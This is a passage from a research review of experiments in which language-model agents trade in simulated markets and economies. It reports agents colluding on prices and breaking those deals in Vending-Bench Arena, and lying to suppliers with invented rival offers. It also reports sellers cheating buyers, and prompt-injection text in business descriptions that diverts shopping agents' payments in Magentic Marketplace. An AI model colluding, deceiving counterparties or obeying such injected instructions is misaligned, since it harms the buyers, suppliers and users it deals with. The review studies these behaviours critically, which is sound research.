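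*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated his experiment with language models as 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, spread from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Supply meets demand at $2.00, with six trades per round. In each of five rounds, the program picks an agent at random up to 300 times. The chosen agent can improve on the best bid or offer, accept the other side's price, or wait.

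The main measure is how widely the trading prices scatter around the equilibrium:

dispersion = 100 × (standard deviation of prices around $2.00) ÷ $2.00

Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieves. The table compares the first round with the fifth, averaged over ten runs for each model.

| Traders | Mean price | Trades | Dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
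| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94 → $2.24 | 5.4 → 4.1 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 2.6 → 3.5 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 → $2.13 | 5.5 → 6.2 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79% → 91% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | $1.80 → $2.03 | 5 → 6 | 11.8 → 3.5 | not given |

None of the models fully converged. The smallest model came closest, and it was the only one whose prices steadily moved closer together, as people's did. The average price alone would be misleading, because GPT-5.4 averaged exactly $2.00 in the first round but made fewer than three trades instead of six.

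Trading was slow mostly because agents usually improved the standing price by a single cent, and GPT-5.4 rarely traded until bid and offer had almost met. If the best bid is $1.00 and the best offer is $3.00, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes 200 improvements, and the round has only 300 turns for all six trades. More turns would probably have produced more trades. Even so, Struski and colleagues argue that a slow market is worse because its price is unreliable for longer.

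When one side had announced a price, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side almost always opened at their own limit, which would have left them no profit. They could have opened with a better price for themselves and conceded later.

Supply and demand stay the same throughout these runs, as they did in the earlier *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024), which repeated only the first of Smith's tests, with GPT-4. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), Smith raised demand partway through his fifth test by adding buyers. In his fourth, where every seller had the same minimum price, the human traders settled above the predicted price and stayed above it after demand fell. People don't always find the new equilibrium, so a test of language models would need human results for the same change to compare against.

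A test of a shock would also need more than five rounds, because with GPT-5.4 mini the price was still falling in the last round. If the experimenter had lowered demand in round three, a further fall might have looked like a response to the shock when the price was only slowly approaching its first equilibrium. A baseline run with the same seed would show the difference, but waiting for the price to settle before changing demand would be simpler.

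### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, by the AI testing company Andon Labs, builds on the single-agent game described in the company's *Vending-Bench 2*. In that game, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by e-mail, orders goods, sets prices and deals with complaints. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can write to one another and trade, but each is scored on its own bank balance.

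During these runs, deliveries arrive late, suppliers quote inflated prices or swap the goods, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. These events are closer to supply shocks than anything in *Agent Bazaar*. But they are part of the game's ordinary difficulty, and the results are final balances, so we can't tell how much a failed supplier cost an agent or how long the agent took to find another.

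The best-documented episode is a price war that the agents started themselves, in a series with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents could e-mail one another under pseudonyms. All three were paying $1.50 for a bottle of water. In the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. According to Inc. Russia, Opus's water sales dropped to zero overnight, and the following day it also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the game's management and demanded a penalty for Opus. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

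So a pricing agent can respond within a day when a rival takes all its customers. But it was responding to another agent, and its new price was one cent lower. This is little evidence of how quickly it would find the right price if the cost of a bottle rose from $1.50 to $2.00.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games in that series. Inc. Russia reports that Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two, and Kimi one. It also reports the researchers' caution that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the findings are closer to single observations than to a firm ranking. None of the three newer models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) colluded in four games, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times. All three still lied to suppliers, for example by inventing cheaper offers from competitors.

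| Average final balance | Alone (six runs) | In the Arena (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Each model earned less with rivals nearby, but on average none came close to bankruptcy. Newer models, different rules and the option to look for cheaper suppliers may all contribute to the contrast with The Crash.

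Other work suggests that ruinous undercutting is only one possible outcome. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that prices among language-model sellers approach the monopoly level in some set-ups, while in others they fall to the level at which no seller would gain by changing its price alone. Prices fell to this lower level when agents saw summaries of past prices and what their rivals charged, which seemed to make high prices harder to maintain. Against simple programs that always undercut, the language-model sellers set a high price early and so kept the programs' prices up too.

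High prices alone don't prove a secret agreement. Struski and colleagues point out that treating them as proof assumes honest traders would reach the competitive price, which their traders failed to do. In the Arena, the e-mails and the agents' written reasoning are better evidence.

### More tourists, same prices

Regmi and colleagues' town has a real change in demand when tourist arrivals rise temporarily, from hour 84 to hour 143. At the peak, the town holds about 14 times as many tourists as before. Agents who own businesses can respond by changing their prices and wages.

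They hardly ever do, to judge by the runs in which the arrival rate stays constant. Between the quietest and the busiest version, with 12 times as many arrivals, business revenue rises 4.62-fold. Regmi and colleagues can split this exactly, because their program tracks every rupee:

1.50 (more businesses with any sales) × 3.07 (more revenue for each of them) ≈ 4.62

Prices play almost no part in it. The agents reprice about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 items on the town's menus, or around 12, and the share is no higher in the busy version. Total wages rise by only 3 per cent, which could be chance, so wages' share of revenue falls from 90 to 20 per cent.

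An economist would expect a surge in customers to push prices up until supply and demand balance. That has little chance of happening here, because agents set prices only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. The owners may still be capable of pricing. A vending agent whose sales drop to zero has an obvious reason to check its price, while a café owner whose takings have tripled may see nothing to fix. Regmi and colleagues also note that the town starts with a complete menu of prices, which makes it easy to leave them alone. A test in which demand fell or a café ran out of food would put more pressure on the owners to change their prices.

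### When customers suddenly want twice as much beer

The clearest case of a demand shock with a measured recovery time comes from the Beer Game, a long-standing business school exercise in which players place orders but nobody sets a price. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each one orders from the next, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Orders and deliveries take time, so a small change in demand can cause larger and larger swings further up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect.

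*EnterpriseBench* (2026) uses a version in which orders take one week to reach the supplier and goods take two weeks to arrive. Weekly customer demand jumps from 100 to 400 units in week two of 25. Even if the retailer reacts immediately, the larger delivery won't arrive before week five. If it has no spare stock, it will owe its customers 900 units by then. If it orders enough each week to clear everything it owes, without counting what it has already ordered, it orders an extra 300, then 600, then 900 units. That is 1,800 in total, twice what it needs. The wholesaler may overreact to these orders in turn.

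In that benchmark, a language model plays only the retailer and fixed formulas run the other three firms, so it tests one agent's judgment. The jump comes so early that there is hardly any calm period before it.

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) puts language-model agents throughout the supply chain and doubles customer demand in round 4 of 20. When the agents exchanged ordinary messages, orders kept swinging for more than ten rounds. In the paper's own method, each agent also tells its neighbors how its order would change if conditions changed, which helps them distinguish a lasting change in demand from a temporary one. With this method, the chain settled within three to four rounds, and its total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251.

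| | Ordinary messages | Messages with "what if" information |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until orders settle | More than 10 | 3 to 4 |
| Total cost of the chain | $7,300 | $4,251 |

Both groups faced the same shock, so the comparison shows the benefit of the extra information but not how much of the $7,300 the shock caused. Measuring that requires a baseline run with no change in demand, and the chain's cost may already be high in such a run. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) finds that language-model agents in the Beer Game vary their decisions from run to run even when customer demand and the state of the chain are the same. Some of the swings after round 4 might therefore have occurred even if demand had not changed.

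## Marketplaces with manipulative or defecting traders

Karten and colleagues' used-car market includes fake sellers from the first round. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), an honest market runs for 50 rounds before cheats join, and more join later, so the same traders can be compared before and after the cheats arrive.

### Why the agents have to trade

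The market has 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, and three goods. Each agent can produce only one good, at a cost of 1 point of utility per unit, and gains nothing from consuming it. A unit of either of the other goods is worth 3 points. There is no money, so the agents barter. One that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods earns:

3 + 3 − (2 × 1) = 4 points

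If it finds no partner, it loses the 2 points that production cost. An agent that makes nothing and trades with nobody earns zero.

Goods also spoil at the start of each round, when every agent loses a fifth of its stock and the program rounds the remainder down to whole units. Five units become four and a single unit disappears, so an agent can't protect itself by hoarding.

An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own. Suppose two agents have made one unit each. An honest swap earns each of them 3 − 1 = 2 points. If the receiver cheats, the proposer loses 1 point, while the cheat keeps its own unit and can swap it with a third agent to end up with 5 points. Under the prompt, all agents owe one another no loyalty and should maximize only their own utility.

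Cheating hurts an agent later because it can trade only with its seven to nine neighbors. Each agent's prompt includes how often each past partner has defected and what happened between the two in the last five rounds. Agents can also message their neighbors privately and broadcast warnings to everyone.

### Defectors in three waves

The defectors in the main experiment are simple scripts that make goods only as bait and never deliver them. Other agents cannot persuade them to change, whereas the fishers in GovSim did persuade a greedy newcomer. Four defectors arrive in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight more in round 151, after which they make up 16 of the 34 agents.

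None of the defectors leaves before the run ends in round 200, so each wave is a shock that turns into sustained pressure. The experiment can show how honest agents cope with them, but not whether the market returns to normal after the defectors leave.

### Eight sets of rules

Ng and Shen ran the same schedule under eight conditions.

| Condition | What it adds to free communication |
|---|---|
| Communication only | Nothing |
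| Global reputation | A public score: 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest trade (1 if honest, 0 if not) |
| Contracting | Two agents can sign a contract, and whoever breaks it pays the other 6 points |
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades for agents who hand them over |
| Governance | A program looks for frequent defection and low activity, and responds with warnings, fines of 2 to 6 points and finally a three-round suspension |
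| Network rewiring | Agents see public scores, can cut links to neighbors and can request new ones |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another |
| Judicial | A complaint costs 1 point. A guilty agent pays 5 and the victim gets 3, while a false complaint costs another 2 |

Under mediation, the agents first propose and vote on rules for the mediator, which is a program. Then, for every trade, each side decides separately whether to let the mediator handle it. If both do, the mediator exchanges the goods and neither side can cheat. If only one does, the mediator follows the rule the agents voted for, which may be to cancel the trade.

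With that rule, an agent that always uses the mediator can't lose its goods to a defector. A defector who also uses the mediator has to deliver, and one who refuses to use it gets nothing. The service is free, so only an agent that wants to cheat loses anything by using it. The agents' prompt includes the rule as an example and advises them to delegate trades with known defectors, so they had some help in finding this solution.

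The reputation score reacts more slowly. Every agent starts with a score of 1, so a newcomer who cheats in every trade falls below 0.5 only after cheating seven victims.

### Utility before and after each wave

The table shows the average utility of an honest agent, added up over each 50-round phase. The last column compares the final phase with the first.

| Condition | No defectors | 4 defectors | 8 defectors | 16 defectors | Change |
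|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | +13% |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | −1% |
| Governance | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 0% |
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | −11% |
| Contracting | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | +6% |
| Global reputation | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | −10% |
| Judicial | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | −8% |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | −15% |

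The market didn't collapse under any of the eight conditions. With communication only, honest agents still earned 89 per cent of their original utility when almost half the population was stealing. They also earned more over the whole run than agents under four of the seven formal institutions.

This is surprising, because Ng and Shen start from the premise that self-interested agents need formal rules to avoid mutual defection. One likely explanation is that every agent, in every condition, sees a record of past partners. An agent that has lost its goods to a partner once can refuse that partner's next offer. Removing the record from the prompt would show how much of the market's stability depends on it.

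Mediation was the only condition in which utility rose after every wave of defectors. Its lead over the communication-only condition grew from 41 points before any defector arrived to 124 points, and only the growth can be evidence of resilience. But no run continued for 200 rounds without defectors, so some of the rise may come from practice that would have helped the agents anyway.

Sanctions and complaints seem to have done harm even in the honest market. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for sanctions to free-riding, in which each agent hopes another will pay for the punishment. But if no agent had used the sanctions, the market with sanctions should have performed like the one with communication only. It earned 189 points in the first phase, compared with 318 for communication only. The honest agents may have been punishing one another, or the run may have gone badly by chance.

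Contracts failed for a more practical reason. Agents drew up 4,817 contracts, but only 3,330 reached the delivery date, and the signatories broke 708 of those. Agents completed 2,717 trades in the contracting market, compared with 12,563 in the market with communication only. Honest agents in the contracting market still earned 93 per cent as much, so the number of trades is a poor measure of welfare here.

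Ng and Shen acknowledge that all these figures come from one run per condition. That is too few to rank conditions with similar results, such as governance and communication-only. The average also doesn't show how unequally the agents shared the gains. The Gini coefficient was 0.221 under mediation and 0.068 under governance.

### Attackers that use language

In the second phase, Ng and Shen attacked the mediated market with language-model agents. The program still made these agents defect in every trade, but they could write messages. Ng and Shen revised the attackers' prompt five times, each time based on what had failed before.

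| Attackers | Honest agents' total utility | Difference from scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scripts | 1,556 | – |
| Version 1 | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| Version 2 | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| Version 3 | 1,452 | −6.7% |
| Versions 4 and 5 (each) | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Version 6 | 1,350 | −13.3% |

Early versions spread false claims that honest agents could check against the public record of trades. The last version combined real trades with suspicions about motives, which nobody could check, and added attractive offers that the attackers never intended to honor. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 1,367 trades with one another, compared with 1,912 when the defectors were scripted.

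The 13.3 per cent loss is hard to interpret because the first attack apparently raised utility by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest that the attacking agents gave the honest ones more opportunities to trade, but that is hard to reconcile with attackers who never deliver. Chance seems a simpler explanation. If chance can change total utility by 14 per cent, it could also account for most of the loss under version 6. Picking the most damaging of six single runs exaggerates the loss further.

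The existing data could help settle this. All seven mediation runs have the same set-up until round 50, before any attacker enters. Reporting utility for those rounds separately would show how much the runs differ by chance.

Ng and Shen conclude that mediation is robust, meaning that honest agents' utility stays positive under attack. This is a low bar, because an agent that doesn't trade earns zero and trading only has to be better than that on average. Their definition also requires a comparison with a market that has no formal mechanism and faces the same attack, but they tested the language-model attackers only on mediation.

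Here, "recovery" has a stricter meaning. After each wave of newcomers, utility dips and then moves back towards its earlier level within 10 to 20 rounds, as honest agents learn to avoid the newcomers or trade with them only through the mediator. This is close to this report's definition of recovery, but the baseline is the same run before the wave rather than an undisturbed run.

The attackers also had little chance to damage the mediator. As the procedure is described, the agents vote on the mediator's rules once, at the start, and the attackers arrive 50 rounds later. A new vote after each wave of attackers would be a harder test.

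### The same market, saved and copied

Running a saved copy of the market undisturbed would provide the missing baseline. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated second-hand marketplace in which 100 agents list goods, haggle, arrange meetings or shipments and rate one another. The team ran the market for 30 simulated days, saved its complete state and continued from separate copies for another seven days.

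Wang and colleagues copied a market of 100 agents and varied the instructions given to the same 20 agents in each copy. In one copy, the 20 agents received the ordinary instructions, which made it the baseline. In another, they also received sales targets and deadlines, and in the third they were ordered to exploit other traders. They kept their goods and history, and the other 80 agents carried on as before. With three starting markets, five models and three sets of instructions, there were 45 continuations.

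| Average over models and markets | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agreed deals that both sides confirmed although the item was missing or worse than described | 15.4% | 33.4% |
| Weekly earnings per agent | $20 | $33 |

With GPT-5.4, the share of bad deals reached 55.5 per cent. Most of the extra earnings came from goods the sellers had never owned.

The 15.4 per cent under ordinary instructions arose even though nobody had asked those sellers to cheat. The platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the seller has to remember that it has already promised the item to someone else. All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, and all did so more often under deadlines. Agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921 under deadlines, so a platform that counted only deals would have recorded an improvement.

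### Restaurants with invented awards

An agent can also mislead buyers without breaking any agreement. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) studies a market in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

A customer's agent starts with a request, such as a certain dish at a restaurant with live music. It searches a catalog, which returns names and short descriptions, then asks some of the businesses about their menus and facilities. A business replies with a message or a formal proposal listing items and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

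The score for a purchase is:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If a dish costs $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12. If the customer required live music and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the $10.

Bansal and colleagues tested markets of 33 customers and 99 businesses and of 100 customers and 300 businesses, and repeated each experiment five times. To test manipulation, they altered how a business describes itself. Some versions contained invented awards or reviews, and others warned customers about the competition. Two more contained text disguised as instructions to the shopping agent, a technique called prompt injection. The stronger one also made false and alarming claims about rivals.

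| Shopping agent's model | Awards, reviews and warnings | Disguised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Practically no effect | Practically no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version, in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after fake awards and reviews | Often all payments |

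The measure is the average number of payments that the manipulative business receives, out of a possible 3.0. For the three most resistant models, it typically stayed below 1.0. Gemini's exception was 1.6. (The paper describes this as a drop, although successful manipulation should raise the figure, so it isn't clear what the 1.6 counts.)

Qwen3-14B also made few payments to manipulators, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. Few successful frauds can therefore mean either that an agent is careful or that it can't complete purchases. The same doubt applies to Karten and colleagues' trained car buyer, which turned down most honest offers.

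### Speed mattered more than lies

Even agents that resisted false claims compared offers poorly. All the models strongly preferred the first proposal they received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions, and so did GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, but with contractors it still chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent of the time.

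A dishonest business would therefore have little need to invent an award, since it could answer faster than its rivals instead. A filter for false claims would not flag a reply for being quick.

Customers in the larger restaurant market also did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3. Their total utility fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that customers who contact more unsuitable businesses receive more poor proposals early on.

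All these disturbances are fixed conditions, and agents don't learn from earlier purchases. A cheated customer can't warn others or avoid the restaurant next time, though such responses probably protected the barter market. Bansal and colleagues describe their markets as static and list unexpected shocks as future work. Microsoft Research's post announcing the platform, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), also presents the set-up as a starting point. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may no longer hold.

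### Sellers who receive bad news

In these experiments, designers either wrote dishonest behavior into a business's description or told an agent to cheat. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets sellers decide whether to cheat, and tests whether news of financial trouble makes them more dishonest.

Ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. A seller can make a high-quality product for $4 or a low-quality one for $2, and may advertise either as high quality. The platform sets the prices at $8 and $3. Buyers value the products at $12 and $4 but learn the true quality only after paying.

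Lei and colleagues compare two sets of rules. In one market, buyers rate sellers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the other, sellers can also back any claim of high quality with a warrant, an $8 deposit. A buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim and receives the deposit if the claim is false.

| Product made → advertised | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High → high | $4 | $4 |
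| Low → low | $1 | $1 |
| Low → high | $6 | −$4 |
| Low → high, with a warrant that the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If p is the chance that a buyer challenges a false claim, a dishonest seller who attaches a warrant can expect:

6 − 8p dollars

This falls below the $4 from honest selling when p is greater than one quarter. But the warrant is voluntary, so a seller who lies without one pays no penalty. The rule works only if buyers learn to distrust claims of high quality that aren't backed by a deposit.

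The economic pressure is a fixed condition, set by a message in the sellers' chat at the start of a run. The message is about higher platform fees, price cuts by competitors, or a loan payment that the seller can't cover. Nothing in the simulated economy changes. No program deducts the fees or collects the loan, and sellers can't join a price war because the platform fixes all prices.

| Message to sellers | Fakes sold per run, ratings only | Fakes sold per run, ratings and warrants |
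|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 (12.8% of sales) | 14.0 (3.0%) |
| Higher fees | 7.4 (1.5%) | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 (2.0%) | 8.0 (1.5%) |
| Loan due | 9.6 (2.2%) | 1.0 (0.2%) |

The number of fakes fell from 45.8 in the markets without a message to fewer than 10 in the markets with bad news. But the markets with a message apparently also had chat between sellers, while those without one did not, though the descriptions conflict on this point. The drop could therefore come from the chat, the message or both. Opening the chat with a neutral message would separate the two effects. Without that control, the experiment can't show whether economic pressure leads sellers to cheat.

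The comparison between the two sets of rules is sounder, because both sets face the same message in each row. There were far fewer fakes with warrants in three of the four rows, but warrants made hardly any difference in the price war, where the five runs varied widely. An honest high-quality sale always earns $4 in this simulation, so only the wording of the message can have had an effect. Lei and colleagues suggest instead that a price war reduces the profit from honest trade.

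The published totals contain another clue about how warrants work. With no message, sellers in the market with warrants sold on average 364.6 genuine high-quality products, 83 honest low-quality ones and 14 fakes:

(364.6 × 4) + (83 × 1) + (14 × 6) = $1,625.40

Lei and colleagues report exactly this profit, with no deduction for lost deposits. The buyers' totals also match. Unless the accounts omit the penalties, no buyer successfully challenged a fake in these runs. The threat of a challenge alone may have changed the sellers' behavior, or the longer prompt, with its examples of penalties, may have steered them towards honesty.

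### Did the sellers plan to cheat?

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers in every round, without storing the questions in the sellers' memory. All of them said they would switch to low quality if the current round were the last. In 63.4 per cent of the interviews, they said they would take on a new identity to escape bad ratings, and in 43.4 per cent they said they would exploit buyers at the start, before ratings exist.

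These answers are weak evidence of what the sellers would do. The questions describe the dishonest option and the profit it brings, and the one about a new identity tells every seller that it has committed fraud, even if it has not. In the reputation-only comparison, 87 per cent of sales were honest.

That honesty is the stranger result, because a seller that cared only about profit would have cheated from the first round on. A seller has $18 to spend per round, enough for nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. The nine would earn $54 if the seller advertised them as high quality and they all sold, compared with $16 for the four high-quality ones. Buyers bought everything on offer in these runs, so bad ratings didn't reduce a seller's sales.

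This also limits what the experiment can show about reputation. Ratings can discipline sellers only if a bad rating drives customers away, and in this experiment it never did. Lei and colleagues plan to test markets in which buyers have less money and so have to choose.

### Individual losses and the survival of the market

These four simulations measure different kinds of damage.

| Simulation | Disturbance | What the main result measures |
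|---|---|---|
| Barter market | Defectors join in three waves | Average welfare of honest traders |
| BazaarBench | 20 of 100 agents get new instructions after day 30 | Sellers' conduct and the deals it affects |
| Magentic Marketplace | Misleading business descriptions from the start | Payments diverted by a manipulator |
| Lei and colleagues' market | Alarming message to sellers at the start | Number of fakes that sellers choose to sell |

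Only Ng and Shen set out to test whether a market survives, and even their market has no rule for failure. Unlike the firms in The Crash, their agents can't go bankrupt, and an agent with negative utility stays in the game. In Lei and colleagues' market, every seller gets a new $18 each round, however badly it did in the previous round. Bansal and colleagues study separate purchases, so a customer who loses money has no later round in which to stop trusting the market.

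High sales and profits, the usual signs of a healthy market, can also hide losses to buyers. If all ten sellers in Lei and colleagues' market made only fakes and the buyers kept spending, each buyer could afford seven fakes at $8 with their $60, and the market would sell 70 products a round. The observed market, with ratings only and no message, sold about 36. Sellers would earn $380 a round instead of $123, while buyers would lose $280 instead of gaining $78.

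Real buyers would eventually stop buying, and trade would collapse. How soon depends on how quickly they notice the fraud and whether they can tell honest sellers from dishonest ones. To observe this, an experimenter would have to give buyers a memory and a reason to leave, add dishonest sellers partway through, and later remove them. Removing them would show whether trust returns, which none of these experiments can test.

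## Simulated economies and cities told of a disaster

The sellers in Lei and colleagues' market read about higher fees that the simulation never charged. Researchers who simulate whole economies and cities use the same technique. Partway through a run, they add a line of news about a pandemic or a hurricane to every agent's prompt, without adding rules or changing other settings. But the model's training data may describe how a famous disaster turned out, so it can be hard to tell whether the agents are responding to the news or reproducing what happened in the real disaster.

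### A new tax and a piece of news

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulates 100 American households month by month. Each prompt gives the household's name, age, city, job, wage, taxes and savings, along with the date and prices. The model, GPT-3.5, returns the household's willingness to work that month and the share of its money it will spend on essential goods, each as a number between 0 and 1.

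In a sample prompt, a professional athlete in New York expects to earn $84,144.58 this month. If the experimenter raises the top tax rate, on monthly income above $42,525, from 37 to 50 per cent, the athlete pays about $5,400 more, even if the change doesn't affect the model's output. The program then divides the revenue equally among all households. Closing a road or cutting wages likewise changes the simulated world directly, and the agents' reactions then have further effects.

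Telling agents about an emergency doesn't change any of the accounts or roads in the simulation. The experimenter therefore can't set the size of such a shock, which depends on how the model interprets the wording.

Some evacuation studies change the simulated world itself. *What improves evacuations* describes a simulation without language models in which researchers vary the number of cars on the road, open extra lanes out of the danger area and change the timing of evacuation orders. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) varied the physical constraints and the information available to a crowd of up to 13,000 language-model agents at a university graduation. The university's emergency team used the results to train volunteers and plan evacuations rather than to forecast how a crowd would behave.

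### Unemployment without layoffs

In EconAgent, the program treats each household's willingness to work as a probability and draws at random whether it works. If average willingness falls from 0.95 to 0.80, about 80 of the 100 households work instead of 95. Each worker produces 168 units of goods a month, so output falls from 15,960 to 13,440 units. The annual unemployment rate is:

unemployment = months in which households did not work ÷ (12 × number of households)

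The simulation has no firms, so nobody can lose a job. A household that works keeps its job, and one that doesn't work gets a new offer the next month. Households are unemployed only when they decline to work, whereas in 2020 many Americans were out of work because their employers had closed or lost their customers. So even a perfect match with the real unemployment curve would not show that the simulation had reproduced its cause.

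Li and colleagues simulated the COVID-19 pandemic by adding one sentence to every prompt after March 2020, stating that the federal government has declared a national emergency in response to the outbreak. Unemployment surged in early 2020 compared with the run without the sentence, and it was still higher after 2021. The figures didn't match the real ones, so Li and colleagues claim only that the simulation reproduces the direction of the change. Annual unemployment generally varied between 2 and 12 per cent in their undisturbed simulation, so one pair of runs is not enough to measure the size of the effect.

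They attribute the lasting rise to the lack of government relief in the simulation. A simpler explanation is that the sentence stayed in the prompts, which therefore continued to describe an ongoing emergency.

### A partial recovery while the emergency continues

*EconAI* repeats this test with GPT-4o-mini and about 100 agents. It adds firms, a longer memory and a measure of economic sentiment, but a household that worked last month still keeps its job. Unemployment again jumped in early 2020. It then fell partway back but stayed higher through 2021 than in the run without the shock. In their written reflections, the households turned to precautionary saving and considered finding other sources of income.

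The declaration stays in the prompts, so this is sustained pressure in the sense used here, and the end of the event can't explain the partial recovery. The households may have adapted. But the program also contains a formula that could produce the same pattern. Each quarter, the model rates the economic outlook, and the program combines this rating with earlier ones:

new sentiment = λ × old sentiment + (1 − λ) × latest rating

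The memory factor λ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the rating falls from 0 to −1 when the emergency begins, then stays there.

| Quarters since the news | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest rating | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sentiment | 0 | −0.20 | −0.49 | −0.83 |

The program uses sentiment to correct the decisions of agents with low confidence. When sentiment is negative, the program lowers their spending and raises their willingness to work. In this example, the correction to willingness to work grows for two years, although the news stays the same. If the model reacts to the declaration at once and the correction then gradually offsets that reaction, unemployment will jump and partly recover without any household learning to cope.

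*EconAI* also includes a version without the sentiment index, used to test the index in ordinary runs. Adding the emergency to that version would show how much of the recovery depends on the formula.

The prompts may also encourage households to return to work. In EconAgent, a household that didn't work last month reads that it "became unemployed and had no income" and then sees a new job offer. Li and colleagues wrote this passage to make agents more inclined to work.

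Wages probably play a smaller part, at least under EconAgent's rules. Wages and prices there respond to the gap between the demand for goods and the stock:

imbalance = (demand − stock) ÷ the larger of the two

If households want 15,000 units and the stock is 13,440, the imbalance is 0.104. The program then raises each wage that month by a random amount of up to about half a per cent (5 per cent of 0.104), which would persuade few people to go back to work in an epidemic.

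A clearer test of recovery would announce partway through the run that the emergency is over. Households would then have a reason to return to work, and the experimenter could measure how long they take and whether unemployment falls back to the undisturbed level. Deleting the sentence without an announcement would be a different test, because the emergency would then remain only in the agents' memories.

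### A hurricane that passes

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, simulate cities in which agents travel, work, shop and exchange messages. The platform can run more than 10,000 agents, and the hurricane experiment uses 1,000. They live in Columbia, South Carolina, and their ages, incomes and home neighborhoods follow census data. During the run, they receive weather updates as Hurricane Dorian, a storm from 2019, arrives and passes. The main measure is:

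activity level = people traveling ÷ population of the area

On average, activity was between 70 and 90 per cent before the hurricane, fell to about 30 per cent when it arrived, and gradually returned to normal afterwards. If normal activity is taken as 80 per cent, the lowest point was about 0.38 times that level.

This recovery follows from the scripted updates, because the agents have no more reason to stay at home once they're told that the storm has passed. The result isn't trivial, since agents who kept dwelling on the storm might have stayed in for longer. But the storm reached them only as weather information, and the experiment as described includes no blocked roads or closed workplaces, so the agents never had to find another route or another job. If some roads stayed closed after the weather cleared, any return to normal activity would depend much more on the agents' own decisions.

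Piao and colleagues compared the simulated trips with location data from the company SafeGraph for 28 August to 5 September 2019. They scaled both series, so the comparison tests the shape of the curves, not the number of trips. Both curves fell around 30 August and recovered in early September, though the size and speed of the response differed somewhat.

The agreement may be partly a coincidence. The days labeled as landfall, 31 August to 2 September, were also the Labor Day weekend. Dorian was near the Bahamas then and didn't pass the South Carolina coast until 5 September. Real residents may therefore have made fewer trips because of the holiday, while the agents stayed in because of the weather updates. Data from the same weekend in another year would show how much of the real drop is normal for a holiday.

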